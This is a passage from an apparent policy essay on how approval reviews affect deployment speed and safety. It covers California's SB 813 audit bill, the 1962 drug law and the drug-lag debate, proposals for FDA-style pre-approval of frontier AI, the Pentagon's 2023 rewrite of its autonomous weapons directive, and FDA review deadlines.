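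That presumption was also removed before Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California wanted when they opposed the original bill. They argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good standards, and could also decide that the standards were too low.

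Because of the change, developers who accept a voluntary audit no longer get a guaranteed legal benefit, which is a problem for supporters of these audits. It is too early to know how many developers will accept one anyway, because the state has until January 2028 to set the criteria for auditors.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have given protection in return for even less. It would have shielded frontier AI developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused over $1 billion in property damage. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that a developer would have needed only to publish a safety plan and not to have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. According to *It's just a bill* (Capitol Fax, 2026), OpenAI said in May 2026 that it did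 not support the liability shield, and it joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, a stronger bill that requires annual outside audits and has since become law.

The RISE Act, a bill in Congress, would protect AI developers from liability for errors when professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use their products to serve clients. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as referred to a Senate committee. Developers would qualify mainly by publishing documents about how their models work and where they fail, and nobody would have to certify that the models were safe.

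A legal shield, like insurance, can make people less careful because someone else bears part of the loss. But an insurer pays for accidents, so it has reason to watch its customers. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, lists ways insurers do this, such as charging riskier customers more and refusing claims when a customer has broken the terms of the policy. With a legal shield, the loss falls on the injured person, who usually has no way to watch the developer beforehand. The certifier could watch the developer, but under the original SB 813 the worst penalty for a negligent certifier was losing its designation.

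### Counting the benefits of deployment

Total harm leaves out the benefits of the extra systems. Suppose each safe system in the example brings 10 units of benefit and the dangerous ones bring none. The vague review yields 80 units of benefit and 200 of harm, a net loss of 120. The clear review with a 25% miss rate yields 720 units of benefit and 500 of harm, a net gain of 220. Most people would probably prefer the clear review, even though it does more harm.

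The clear review is worse than the vague one if the dangerous systems it allows do enough harm. Replacing the vague review with the clear one adds 64 safe systems and 3 dangerous ones. If each safe system provides 10 units of benefit, the change is worth making only when each dangerous system does less than about 213 units of harm. A faulty surgical robot might stay under that limit. A system that could start a war or help someone cause a pandemic would be far above it, and reviewers would need a miss rate much closer to zero.

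With weapons, the people who benefit may not be the ones who are harmed. Horowitz argues in War on the Rocks that the war in Ukraine has shown the need for AI-enabled weapons, because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted systems. An army whose drones keep working under jamming gains a great deal. But if the weapons choose the wrong targets, the victims may be civilians on the other side, whom the reviewing government has less reason to consider.

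### If the technology spreads without review

The critics also assume in their numbers that a vague review holds most systems back. If developers would instead deploy those systems without review, one in five of those deployed would be dangerous. A clear review that lets through 5 dangerous systems then reduces total harm if developers would otherwise have deployed more than 25 of the 100. If they would have deployed all 100, the review prevents three-quarters of the harm.

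This comparison is realistic for frontier AI, since US law does not require companies to get approval before releasing a model. A clear review with a fairly high miss rate could still be an improvement, provided it did not also make people trust the models too much or protect developers from lawsuits.

The reply is less convincing for autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch names ten countries that are investing heavily in them, including China, Russia, Iran and the United States, so American restraint alone would not stop the spread. Campaigners want a treaty, but the International Human Rights Clinic acknowledges that these ten countries have consistently resisted calls to negotiate one. Still, the United States also contributes to the spread. Human Rights Watch points out that the directive allows sales of these weapons to other countries, after which the United States no longer has exclusive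 control over them. If a clearer review leads to more American weapons and more exports, it could increase the number that other countries use without a comparable review.

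## The view that reviews slow deployment however they are designed

Some people think any serious review slows deployment, because developers have to gather evidence and wait for an answer, and that clearer rules change this very little. They differ from the supporters and critics described so far, who mostly agree that a clear review brings a technology into use sooner. Some of them oppose prior approval because it keeps useful products from people who need them, while others want it for frontier AI because it would delay the most powerful systems.

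### The drug lag

The case against delay took shape in a debate about a 1962 US drug law. Under the 1938 law, passed after the sulfanilamide deaths, a company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and could sell it 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Then the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept it off the US market, but Seidman recounts in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that US doctors had already given it to about 20,000 patients as an experimental drug, and that ten women who took it early in pregnancy had babies with deformities.

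Congress responded by making companies prove in controlled trials that a drug works. It also gave the FDA some control over tests on people and ended the 60-day default. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for one drug in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

The number of drugs with a new active compound fell from 233 in 1957–61 to 76 in 1967–71, according to *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978). Critics complained of a "drug lag" behind other countries.

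In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure how much the 1962 drug law had reduced the number of new drugs. He fitted a model to data from 1948 to 1962 that assumed companies introduced more drugs after demand for medicine had grown. He then used the model to predict how many drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the law. Far fewer appeared than it predicted, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

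Peltzman also asked whether the law had saved patients from useless drugs. If companies had been fooling doctors with exaggerated claims, demand for a new drug should have dropped as doctors learned the truth. He compared demand just after launch with demand four years later and found little difference, even for drugs launched before 1962. He concluded that the law had little waste to prevent.

According to Seidman, Peltzman estimated that patients saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but lost $300–400 million from having fewer drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million from weaker competition. The net loss was $250–350 million a year, which the Becker Friedman Institute reports Peltzman compared to a 5–10% tax on all prescriptions. More tentatively, he thought patients would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of disasters like thalidomide to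 get major advances sooner.

### Objections to Peltzman's estimate

The FDA replied that companies were still introducing important new drugs at about the same rate as before, so patients had lost only minor ones. Peltzman answered that the FDA's idea of importance was subjective, and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a significant change. Sales figures also count against the FDA's reply. Grabowski and colleagues found that new drugs' share of all prescription drug sales fell from 20% to 5.5%, at least as steeply as the number of new drugs.

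At a Senate hearing in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson objected that sales do not show what a drug is worth, because doctors often prescribe badly. Seidman similarly argues that doctors learn little from experience without large controlled trials. Steady demand for a drug might therefore mean only that doctors had not noticed it didn't work. But Peltzman also had ratings from medical experts, who judged fewer than 10% of new drugs ineffective both before and after 1962.

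The most serious objection is that Peltzman blamed the law for the entire shortfall. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and drug companies, better science had made safety testing more thorough and expensive, and researchers may have run out of easy discoveries. To separate these causes, Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which had the same science and its own thalidomide victims but did not require proof that drugs worked until 1971.

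Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American research productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, the law accounts for the remaining factor of two. In fuller estimates, the law multiplied the cost of developing a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3. So Peltzman was probably right that the law greatly reduced the supply of new drugs, but wrong to blame it for the whole fall.

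Britain began its own safety reviews in 1963, so this comparison is between a heavier review and a lighter one. Peltzman likewise compared the 1962 law with the 1938 law, not with an unregulated market. The new law both raised the standard of proof and removed the time limit, and the FDA's average approval time rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. This is good evidence that a change of design can make a review slower, but it does not show that every design is slow.

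### The case against an "FDA for AI"

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that advanced AI models might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release. Officials later rewrote a draft order to forbid mandatory licensing. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* reports that David Sacks, a presidential adviser, still worried that voluntary reviews might become mandatory.

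Opponents of Hassett's idea revived the drug-lag argument. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* attributes thousands of deaths a year to the late approval of beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. It argues that officials are too cautious because the public blames them for harmful drugs but not for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting. It also argues that because AI has so many uses, delaying a model could hold back the whole economy. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, adds that other countries would keep releasing models, including some that anyone can download, so the United States would face delays without much gain in safety.

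Out of Control contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model typically stays current. The comparison is unfair to the FDA, because those years include laboratory research and trials, some of which companies would do anyway. But even the FDA's 6-to-10-month review would take up at least 40% of a model's useful life.

Opponents also argue that approval favours large firms. If a review costs a developer $5 million in testing and paperwork, that is 0.5% of the budget for a company spending $1 billion on a model, but half the budget for one spending $10 million. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, argues that small firms cannot easily absorb fixed costs like these.

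A regulator could exempt small developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes regulating only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Belfield expects such training to cost billions of dollars, which only the largest companies can afford, but accepts that the proposal would make less sense if better methods let developers train frontier models cheaply. An exemption also does little for a start-up that builds its product on a large company's model and has to wait for that model's approval.

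### The case for approval as a deliberate delay

People who want AI to arrive later worry that companies are making it more powerful faster than researchers are learning to make it safe. Governments also need time to hire experts, write standards and set up enforcement. If a mistake with a very capable system could be irreversible, extra time before anyone builds one is valuable even if it delays benefits. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes a widespread feeling in early 2023 that the "frenzied" AI industry needed some friction.

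*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points out that governments tend to regulate after a disaster, as Congress did when it reformed banking only after the Great Recession. The paper argues that this may be too late for an AI system that surpasses human intelligence, and examines how the government could require approval before a company trains a model, releases it for download or offers access to it online.

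Belfield also suggests that regulators might eventually approve the largest training runs in advance, as they do rocket launches, because a model can do harm or be stolen before its release. Belfield does not want approval for the sake of delay, and thinks that sharing risk assessments with a government would add little work because companies already make them when they plan a training run.

How long a review delays deployment depends on what the developer may do while waiting for approval. Suppose a company trains three models in a row, each taking 12 months, and the third is the first dangerous one. Each review takes 4 months.

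| Rule | Month the third model exists | Month of its release |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 36 | 36 |
| Approval before release | 36 | 40 |
| Approval before training, with later reviews held during the previous run | 40 | 40 |
| Approval before training, with each review held after the previous run | 48 | 48 |

If safety researchers need 48 months to prepare for the third model, only the last rule gives them enough time. Requiring approval before release does not delay the building of the model. Helen Toner of Georgetown University raised this problem in a May 2026 news article reposted by Encode, an AI policy group. Many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally, and barriers to release would make independent experts wait longer for access to those models. A review at the wrong stage could therefore slow safety research too.

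One remedy is to make companies evaluate an internal model before they use it to develop the next one. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is sceptical of new AI rules but finds this more practical than banning self-improving AI, which nobody has clearly defined. Lorica still asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model had met them.

The time gained also shrinks if developers abroad catch up, as Castro expects. Belfield's answer is an international agreement under which only countries with certified regulation could import the most advanced AI chips. Belfield concedes that building such institutions may take years or decades.

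Governments could prepare for dangerous AI systems without trying to delay them. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock agree that institutions take a long time to build, but they want governments to start now by hiring staff, gathering information and preparing to test models, while placing only negligible burdens on companies. ICLE prefers to wait before making new rules so that regulators can learn more before imposing costs that are hard to reverse. Supporters of delaying AI also want to keep options open, but they think a dangerous AI system would be harder to reverse than a bad rule.

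### When a review adds less delay than it seems

A review delays deployment by less than its full length if companies would have waited anyway. Grabowski and colleagues cite an Eli Lilly executive who thought drug companies would have adopted many of the new safety tests without any law, to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. The threefold fall in Britain suggests that much of the slowdown would have happened without the 1962 law.

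The same law also produced very different delays under different managers. Seidman reports that the FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because one official who distrusted drug companies could block them. The agency then removed the bottlenecks. William Wardell, a pharmacologist who had argued that the United States was losing more than it gained from its caution, told Congress in 1974 that the FDA had "improved markedly". *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* likewise credits new managers with clearing a backlog of blood pressure drugs. But Mercatus Center's *Effects of the Medical Device User Fee and Modernization Act* found that the fees Congress introduced to speed up medical device reviews failed to do so.

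Some opponents of approval accept that a vague process can be worse than a formal one. Rasser recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that in June 2026 government action took two leading US AI models offline for 18 days. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) calls FDA-style approval deeply flawed but argues that it at least offers technical grounds for decisions and some predictability. Under the informal process, nobody knew what would make a model safe enough to release.

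### Changing only the clarity of a review

To find out whether clear criteria alone speed deployment, researchers would need a regulator that published clear criteria while keeping the same standard, staff and deadlines. They could then compare the time from the start of development to first sale with the time for similar products whose criteria had not changed. The time should fall if clear criteria speed deployment, and stay about the same if reviews are slow however regulators design them. The researchers would also have to check whether developers started projects they would have avoided under the old rules.

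Stern's study of medical devices comes closest to this test. It found that approval times fell by about 40% (6.1 months) after FDA guidance. The time saved could matter a good deal to a company, since Stern roughly estimates in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* that the extra months a pioneer spends in approval cost about 8% of a device's lifetime revenue. But Stern measured time in approval, not the whole time to deployment, and reviewers' growing experience may explain part of the fall. The result also may not apply to drugs, since earlier studies found that pioneering drugs had an advantage in approval.

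Even so, the study is evidence against the claim that design makes little difference. The figures imply that approval still took about nine months after the guidance, so the study does not show that a clear review is faster than no review. Opponents of delay can still object to those nine months. People who want an approval requirement in order to gain time would gain less of it under clear criteria, but they could keep the criteria clear and ask for a minimum waiting period.

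## Whether a clearer review procedure has sped up autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's 2023 rewrite of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, probably made a senior review easier to start, but there is no public evidence that any weapon reached the troops sooner as a result. Stern could estimate the effect of clearer guidance on medical devices because the FDA records when it receives each application and when it makes a decision. The Pentagon publishes no such dates for its senior reviews of autonomous weapons. The effect of clearer rules would also be hard to isolate because the rewrite loosened some rules while clarifying others, and it appeared eleven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which gave the US military other reasons to want autonomy.

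### The legal review that comes first

Senior review adds to an older check. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires any state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The state's lawyers ask, for example, whether the weapon causes needless suffering and whether soldiers can direct it at military targets instead of hitting civilians and fighters alike. Each state reviews its own weapons, and the article sets no deadline and does not require the state to publish the result.

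The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's 2023 directive requires a similar legal review whenever a military service intends to buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The lawyers must consider all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war.

Autonomy makes legal review harder, because whether a weapon is lawful may depend on where it operates. A drone that attacks anything shaped like a warship might be lawful in the open ocean and unlawful in a harbour full of ferries. The lawyers reviewing it need to know how commanders plan to use it and how well it distinguishes warships from other vessels.

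A weapon that is exempt from senior review still needs a legal review, testing and approval through the ordinary procurement system. The exemption removes only one layer of checking, so a project manager may still wait a long time for the rest.

### Which weapons need senior review

A project manager first has to work out whether the weapon is autonomous. A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects the target or specific group of targets, even if the weapon then finds its own way there. Under the 2023 text, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A drone that an operator sends after one formation is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches an area for any tank of a certain model is autonomous. In his commentary *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, calls this definition the most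 significant clarification in the new text.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. So are some autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against equipment (as opposed to people) under an operator's supervision, and weapons such as jammers that disrupt equipment without physical force. These hypothetical cases show how the exemptions changed:

| Weapon | 2012 text | 2023 text |
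|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a tank chosen by an operator | Exempt | Exempt |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor on board supervises | Exempt | Exempt |
| A jammer that chooses which enemy radar to disrupt | Exempt | Exempt |
| An air-defence launcher that protects a base from another site, supervised over a network | Senior review | Exempt |
| A supervised gun that defends an uncrewed boat against enemy boats | Senior review | Exempt |
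| A drone that searches an area and attacks any tank of one model | Senior review | Senior review |
| A supervised gun that defends a base by choosing people to shoot | Senior review | Senior review |

A weapon that can operate either autonomously or semi-autonomously needs a senior review if its developers intend it to operate autonomously. If they intend only semi-autonomous use, it is exempt, even if the same hardware could do more after a software update. The military must still seek approval before using an exempt weapon autonomously.

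### The two approvals and the waiver

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development, which begins after early research and prototypes: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The reviewers can refuse approval, in which case the flowchart ends with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system," and they have no deadline for deciding.

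At the first stage, reviewers mostly judge a design and a set of plans. They check that commanders will be able to exercise appropriate human judgment, that the weapon will stay within limits of time and place, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects other than the target, and that the plans include realistic tests. At the second stage, tests must have shown how the weapon performs against an adversary who tries to defeat it, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Operators also need training, and a completed legal review must replace the preliminary one.

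The Deputy Secretary's waiver for urgent cases is now easier to request. In 2012 the officials who could request one were "USD(P), USD(AT&L), *and* CJCS", the three reviewers at the time. The 2023 list replaces "and" with "or", and Scharre points out that in theory any one reviewer can now ask without the others' agreement.

### What became clearer in 2023

The 2012 directive required a review but didn't explain how to get one. Under the new one, officials send requests to the policy under secretary, for the attention of the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. A working group of lawyers, testers, engineers and military staff can advise them on whether a weapon needs a review and what problems it might meet. The new directive also defines two terms that the old one didn't, "formal development" and "fielding", which are the events that trigger the approvals.

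Another change concerned software updates. In his 2022 CSIS article, Allen warned that developers have to retrain machine-learning models often as battlefield conditions change, and that requiring a new senior review each time could turn a formidable barrier into an insurmountable one. Under the 2023 text, an approved weapon needs a new review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the reviewers approved. Developers therefore shouldn't need a new review for every update, though they may still argue about what is substantial.

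Some of the clarifications make the process stricter. Officials now have to document that a weapon is exempt from review, before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre explains that the procurement process previously had no step for this, so a weapon that needed a review could proceed without anyone checking whether it did. Senior reviewers must also verify 14 items across the two stages, up from 11. The new items cover risks to non-targets and, at both stages, the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

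The review procedure is now much clearer than the standard for passing it. The directive requires officials to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability but does not specify them. A developer can follow the flowchart and still reach the reviewers without knowing how often a weapon is allowed to misidentify a target. To give developers an early answer, the criteria would need to include these thresholds.

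### What became looser

Under the old text, supervised weapons could defend a crewed base or ship without senior review, but their supervisors had to be in the same place, where they could walk over and switch off a weapon that malfunctioned. The 2023 text also exempts networked defences located elsewhere. Breaking Defense notes that if the network fails, a remote supervisor may be unable to see anything or give orders, while the weapon can keep firing. Continued firing could save lives if an enemy jams the network just before a missile attack. It could also kill people, since automatic defences make mistakes, as when Patriot launchers fired in error in 2003.

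The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles is new, and it is broader than the one for bases and crewed ships because it isn't limited to sudden or overwhelming attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". The owners of a drone flying over enemy territory could describe almost any weapon on board as defensive. He imagined a robotic dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it came across enemy tanks, it could fight them as long as it didn't target people, even though tanks usually have people inside.

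Two other changes are smaller than they first appear. The Department of Defense's 2012 text did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 text allows a waiver of the whole section on senior review, including its legal items, but the services still have a separate duty to review every weapon's legality. The 2023 text also drops a 2012 rule that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must be unable to choose new targets after losing contact with its operator. A drone designed to choose its own targets when the link fails would still need a senior review as an autonomous weapon, unless an exemption applied, but designers of other drones no longer have this explicit instruction to prevent it.

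Whether a review procedure is made clearer or looser affects safety as well as speed. Reviewers can still refuse a project that reaches them sooner because of a flowchart, but an exemption can let a gun on an uncrewed boat enter service sooner by skipping senior review.

Horowitz presented the rewrite mainly as a clarification. He said in Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023) that his office had wanted people inside and outside the Pentagon to understand the directive the same way. He also told reporters that the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and that this requirement had prompted the release. So the rewrite is not evidence that officials had found weapons were being delayed.

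### Whether vagueness held weapons back

The best evidence that the old text deterred people is that senior officers thought it imposed a rule that did not exist. The counter-drone colonel in Allen's account cited such a rule, and so did General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command. Murray said in April 2021 that a human had to be part of any decision to use lethal force against another human, and that he thought this was well within current policy. Breaking Defense reported this requirement as official policy at the time.

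An officer with these beliefs might well leave autonomy out of a weapon's requirements. But neither man named a project he had stopped or delayed. Murray was also describing his personal limit, and he might have set the same one after reading the directive. A flowchart will not change the mind of an official who dislikes the idea of autonomous killing and finds a supposed ban convenient.

Horowitz found that the false beliefs also outlasted the rewrite. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (June 2026) predicted that the next update might relax some rules while "retaining human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems". The directive has never contained such requirements. If a mistaken belief in a ban was a large obstacle, the clearer text removed less of it than supporters hoped. Most officers probably learn the policy from speeches and colleagues, and Horowitz recommends that the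 department change how its officials talk about human control.

### A review that nobody was known to have used

Whether review speeds up or slows down weapons is hard to test if no weapon goes through it. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. The Congressional Research Service also found that no weapon was known to have gone through it, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). In 2022 Allen wrote that no Pentagon organisation had tried to take a weapon through the review.

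The senior review therefore cannot have delayed a weapon in its first seven years by making it wait for signatures. Any delay must have come from people who avoided the process or never learned that they could use it. The review also cannot have caught a dangerous weapon in that time, or reassured soldiers about a safe one.

Allen takes the absence of attempts as perhaps the strongest proof of how demanding the review is, but there are other explanations. The Congressional Research Service gave a simpler one: the United States was not known to be developing weapons of this kind. Even in early 2023, according to Breaking Defense, the most advanced autonomous programmes, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter ship, were still experimental. Research and prototypes don't need senior approval, so these programmes had not yet reached the first stage of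 review. The military could also have relied on exemptions for existing weapons such as the Phalanx, a ship's gun with an automatic mode that the Navy has used since 1980. The Deputy Secretary might also have granted waivers, which would fit the spokesperson's statement too.

A lack of candidates seems at least as plausible an explanation as fear. If it was the main reason, a clearer text would have changed little in 2015, but the one that arrived in 2023 could have been useful because some prototypes were then approaching formal development.

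In 2023, the Pentagon stopped saying whether any weapons had completed a senior review. Five days after the new directive took effect, an official told campaigners at a briefing that staff were constantly discussing which weapons it covered, but would not say whether any had completed a review. That September, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. The number of senior reviews since 2023 could therefore be anywhere from zero to several dozen.

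Secrecy about individual weapons is understandable, but annual totals would reveal much less. The department could publish how many requests it received and how many it approved, refused or waived. It could also publish how many weapons officials recorded as exempt, which the 2023 text requires them to document. A rise in requests would suggest that clearer steps had encouraged developers to seek approval, while if only exemptions rose, that would suggest developers were moving faster by avoiding the review.

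### Separating the directive from the war

Even reliable totals would not show whether the clearer procedure sped up deployment. Horowitz gives the war in Ukraine as one reason for updating the directive. He also gives preparation for a possible conflict in the Indo-Pacific, where communications may fail, as a reason to field more autonomous weapons. A military that expects to fight China without reliable radio links would want these weapons under either version of the directive.

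Some invented numbers show how researchers might separate the influences. They could count the new weapons that the military fielded in the five years before and after the rewrite:

| Kind of weapon | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons that an operator steers and fires remotely | 20 | 40 | 2 times |
| Autonomous weapons that were exempt under both texts | 4 | 12 | 3 times |
| Autonomous weapons that became exempt in 2023 | 2 | 12 | 6 times |

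Neither the false beliefs about a ban nor the new exemptions applied to remotely operated weapons, so their growth would give a rough estimate of the effect of war and larger budgets. The weapons that had always been exempt tripled, which is 1.5 times the growth of remotely operated weapons, and clearing up the false beliefs might account for the difference. The newly exempt weapons grew twice as much as the always-exempt ones, which would suggest that the looser rules also had an effect.

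Real data would be harder to interpret. Jamming in Ukraine has made remote control less reliable, so the war increases demand for autonomous weapons in particular. The war would then account for part of the factor of 1.5, and researchers could not easily say how much. The numbers would probably also be small, so one large programme could change the result.

Events in Ukraine suggest that demand can do much to speed up autonomous weapons. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in 2024, with AI identifying the targets. Ukraine is not subject to Pentagon directives, and its forces had reason to try whatever worked because they were fighting for survival.

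The US military has changed much else besides the directive. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command in September 2026 to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems, citing Ukraine's experience. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to reach initial operational capability. If the military fields many more autonomous weapons in 2028, the command, its budget and its four-star commander could each explain the increase, as could the clearer review procedure.

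Many counter-drone weapons defend a base or ship against incoming equipment, so they can qualify for an exemption from senior review, as the colonel's did. Yet *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth issued a separate memo on them in autumn 2026 because the ordinary approvals for buying and fielding them had historically taken so long. For these weapons, at least, a clearer senior review could not have removed the main administrative obstacle.

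### The order to rewrite the directive again

The Trump administration has treated review mainly as an obstacle. In January 2026 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, issued three memoranda that set an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption". The memorandum gives no example of a weapon that Directive 3000.09 delayed.

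NSPM-11 ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The new version must follow a policy of removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, meet a requirement for rigorous testing of AI systems, and support the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. An official could therefore cite the memorandum to support either a shorter review or a more thorough one. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026, three months after the deadline.

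This wait causes developers some of the same problems as a vague review. A team about to begin formal development doesn't know whether its weapon will need senior approval under the new text, or what the reviewers will ask. Annual revision could prolong this uncertainty, because the rules might change several times between the first and second approvals of a weapon that takes five years to develop. But frequent revision would also let officials correct a confusing definition quickly, instead of living with it for a decade as they did after 2012.

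The definition of "autonomous weapon" is still in dispute, as Noah Tan argued in Just Security in July 2026. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the term cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile that delivers the force. If the Pentagon adopted this definition, its directive might become both clearer and much broader, and some software teams that now face no senior review could need one.

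Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, fears that a hasty update will make deployment harder later. In a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Gallego's office (2026), he argued that friendly fire or harm to civilians could lead allies to restrict American use of their bases and airspace. An adversary might manipulate a poorly tested weapon to cause such an incident. He asked what safeguards the update would contain, whether the Pentagon had studied this threat, and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory. His argument resembles the supporters' claim that safety builds trust, but it concerns the trust of foreign governments, which could undo most of the benefit of faster deployment by refusing to host the weapons.

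### The Senate's version

Congress may take some of the decision away from the Pentagon. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the existing senior review into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. The committee's Republican majority accepted text that largely follows a Democratic bill. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision by Senator Mark Kelly to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The draft has no legal force unless both houses pass it and the president signs it.

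A law would be harder to change than a directive, which the Deputy Secretary can reissue, so developers could base their plans on it for longer. The draft would also partly define "appropriate levels of human judgment" by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or stop it. The weapon would need a fail-safe that allows manual control, and would have to keep records of how it selected targets.

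These criteria are clearer than the current ones, but they might be harder for some weapons to meet. Horowitz describes a future missile that uses an AI-enabled seeker to search for an aircraft after launch, in a place where communications don't work, so nobody could overrule it in flight. He thinks it would satisfy the current directive because a commander authorises the attack and an operator fires the missile. Under the Senate's list, a reviewer might reject it because nobody could intervene after launch. An early rejection would save its developer money but would not get the missile to the troops any sooner.

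The committee would also have the Pentagon keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If researchers had access to the data, they could study whether weapons that had passed the senior review caused fewer accidents than exempt ones. Public information does not currently allow that comparison.

These reviews all depend on people who can test weapons. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees standards for realistic trials and judges whether the results give enough confidence in the weapons it supervises. The Senate draft would make it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adversaries who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request for the coming year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports.

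Suppose the office has enough staff to evaluate 12 weapons a year and the services send it 8. If the cut reduces its capacity by two-thirds, it can evaluate only 4. After three years, 12 weapons are waiting, and a new arrival faces a three-year queue. The office could avoid the queue by spending half the effort a full evaluation takes on each weapon, but it would probably miss more faults. A real cut might do less damage if the office found cheaper methods or the services did more of the testing themselves. Still, a flowchart cannot make up for missing testers, and officials under orders to move quickly will be tempted to accept less thorough tests rather than a longer wait.

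## Whether deadlines for drug review cost safety

The FDA has reviewed drugs under deadlines since 1992, which may lead reviewers to hurry. Drugs it approves just before a deadline seem to have more safety problems later, although FDA economists dispute this. Reviews have become faster since 1992, but it is unclear how much the deadlines contributed, because the FDA also hired many more reviewers over the same period.

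### Fees in exchange for deadlines

In the two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Companies and patient groups wanted faster decisions, and the agency wanted more staff. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that the FDA spends on reviewing their drugs, and in return the FDA promises to act on 90% of applications by a set date. The listed fee for an application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $233,000 in 1996, according to Olson's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* In 2008, user fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

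The review period starts when a company submits its application. The FDA originally had 12 months to review a standard drug and 6 for a priority drug, meaning one that improves significantly on existing treatments or treats a condition that has no satisfactory treatment. In 1997 Congress cut the standard period to 10 months.

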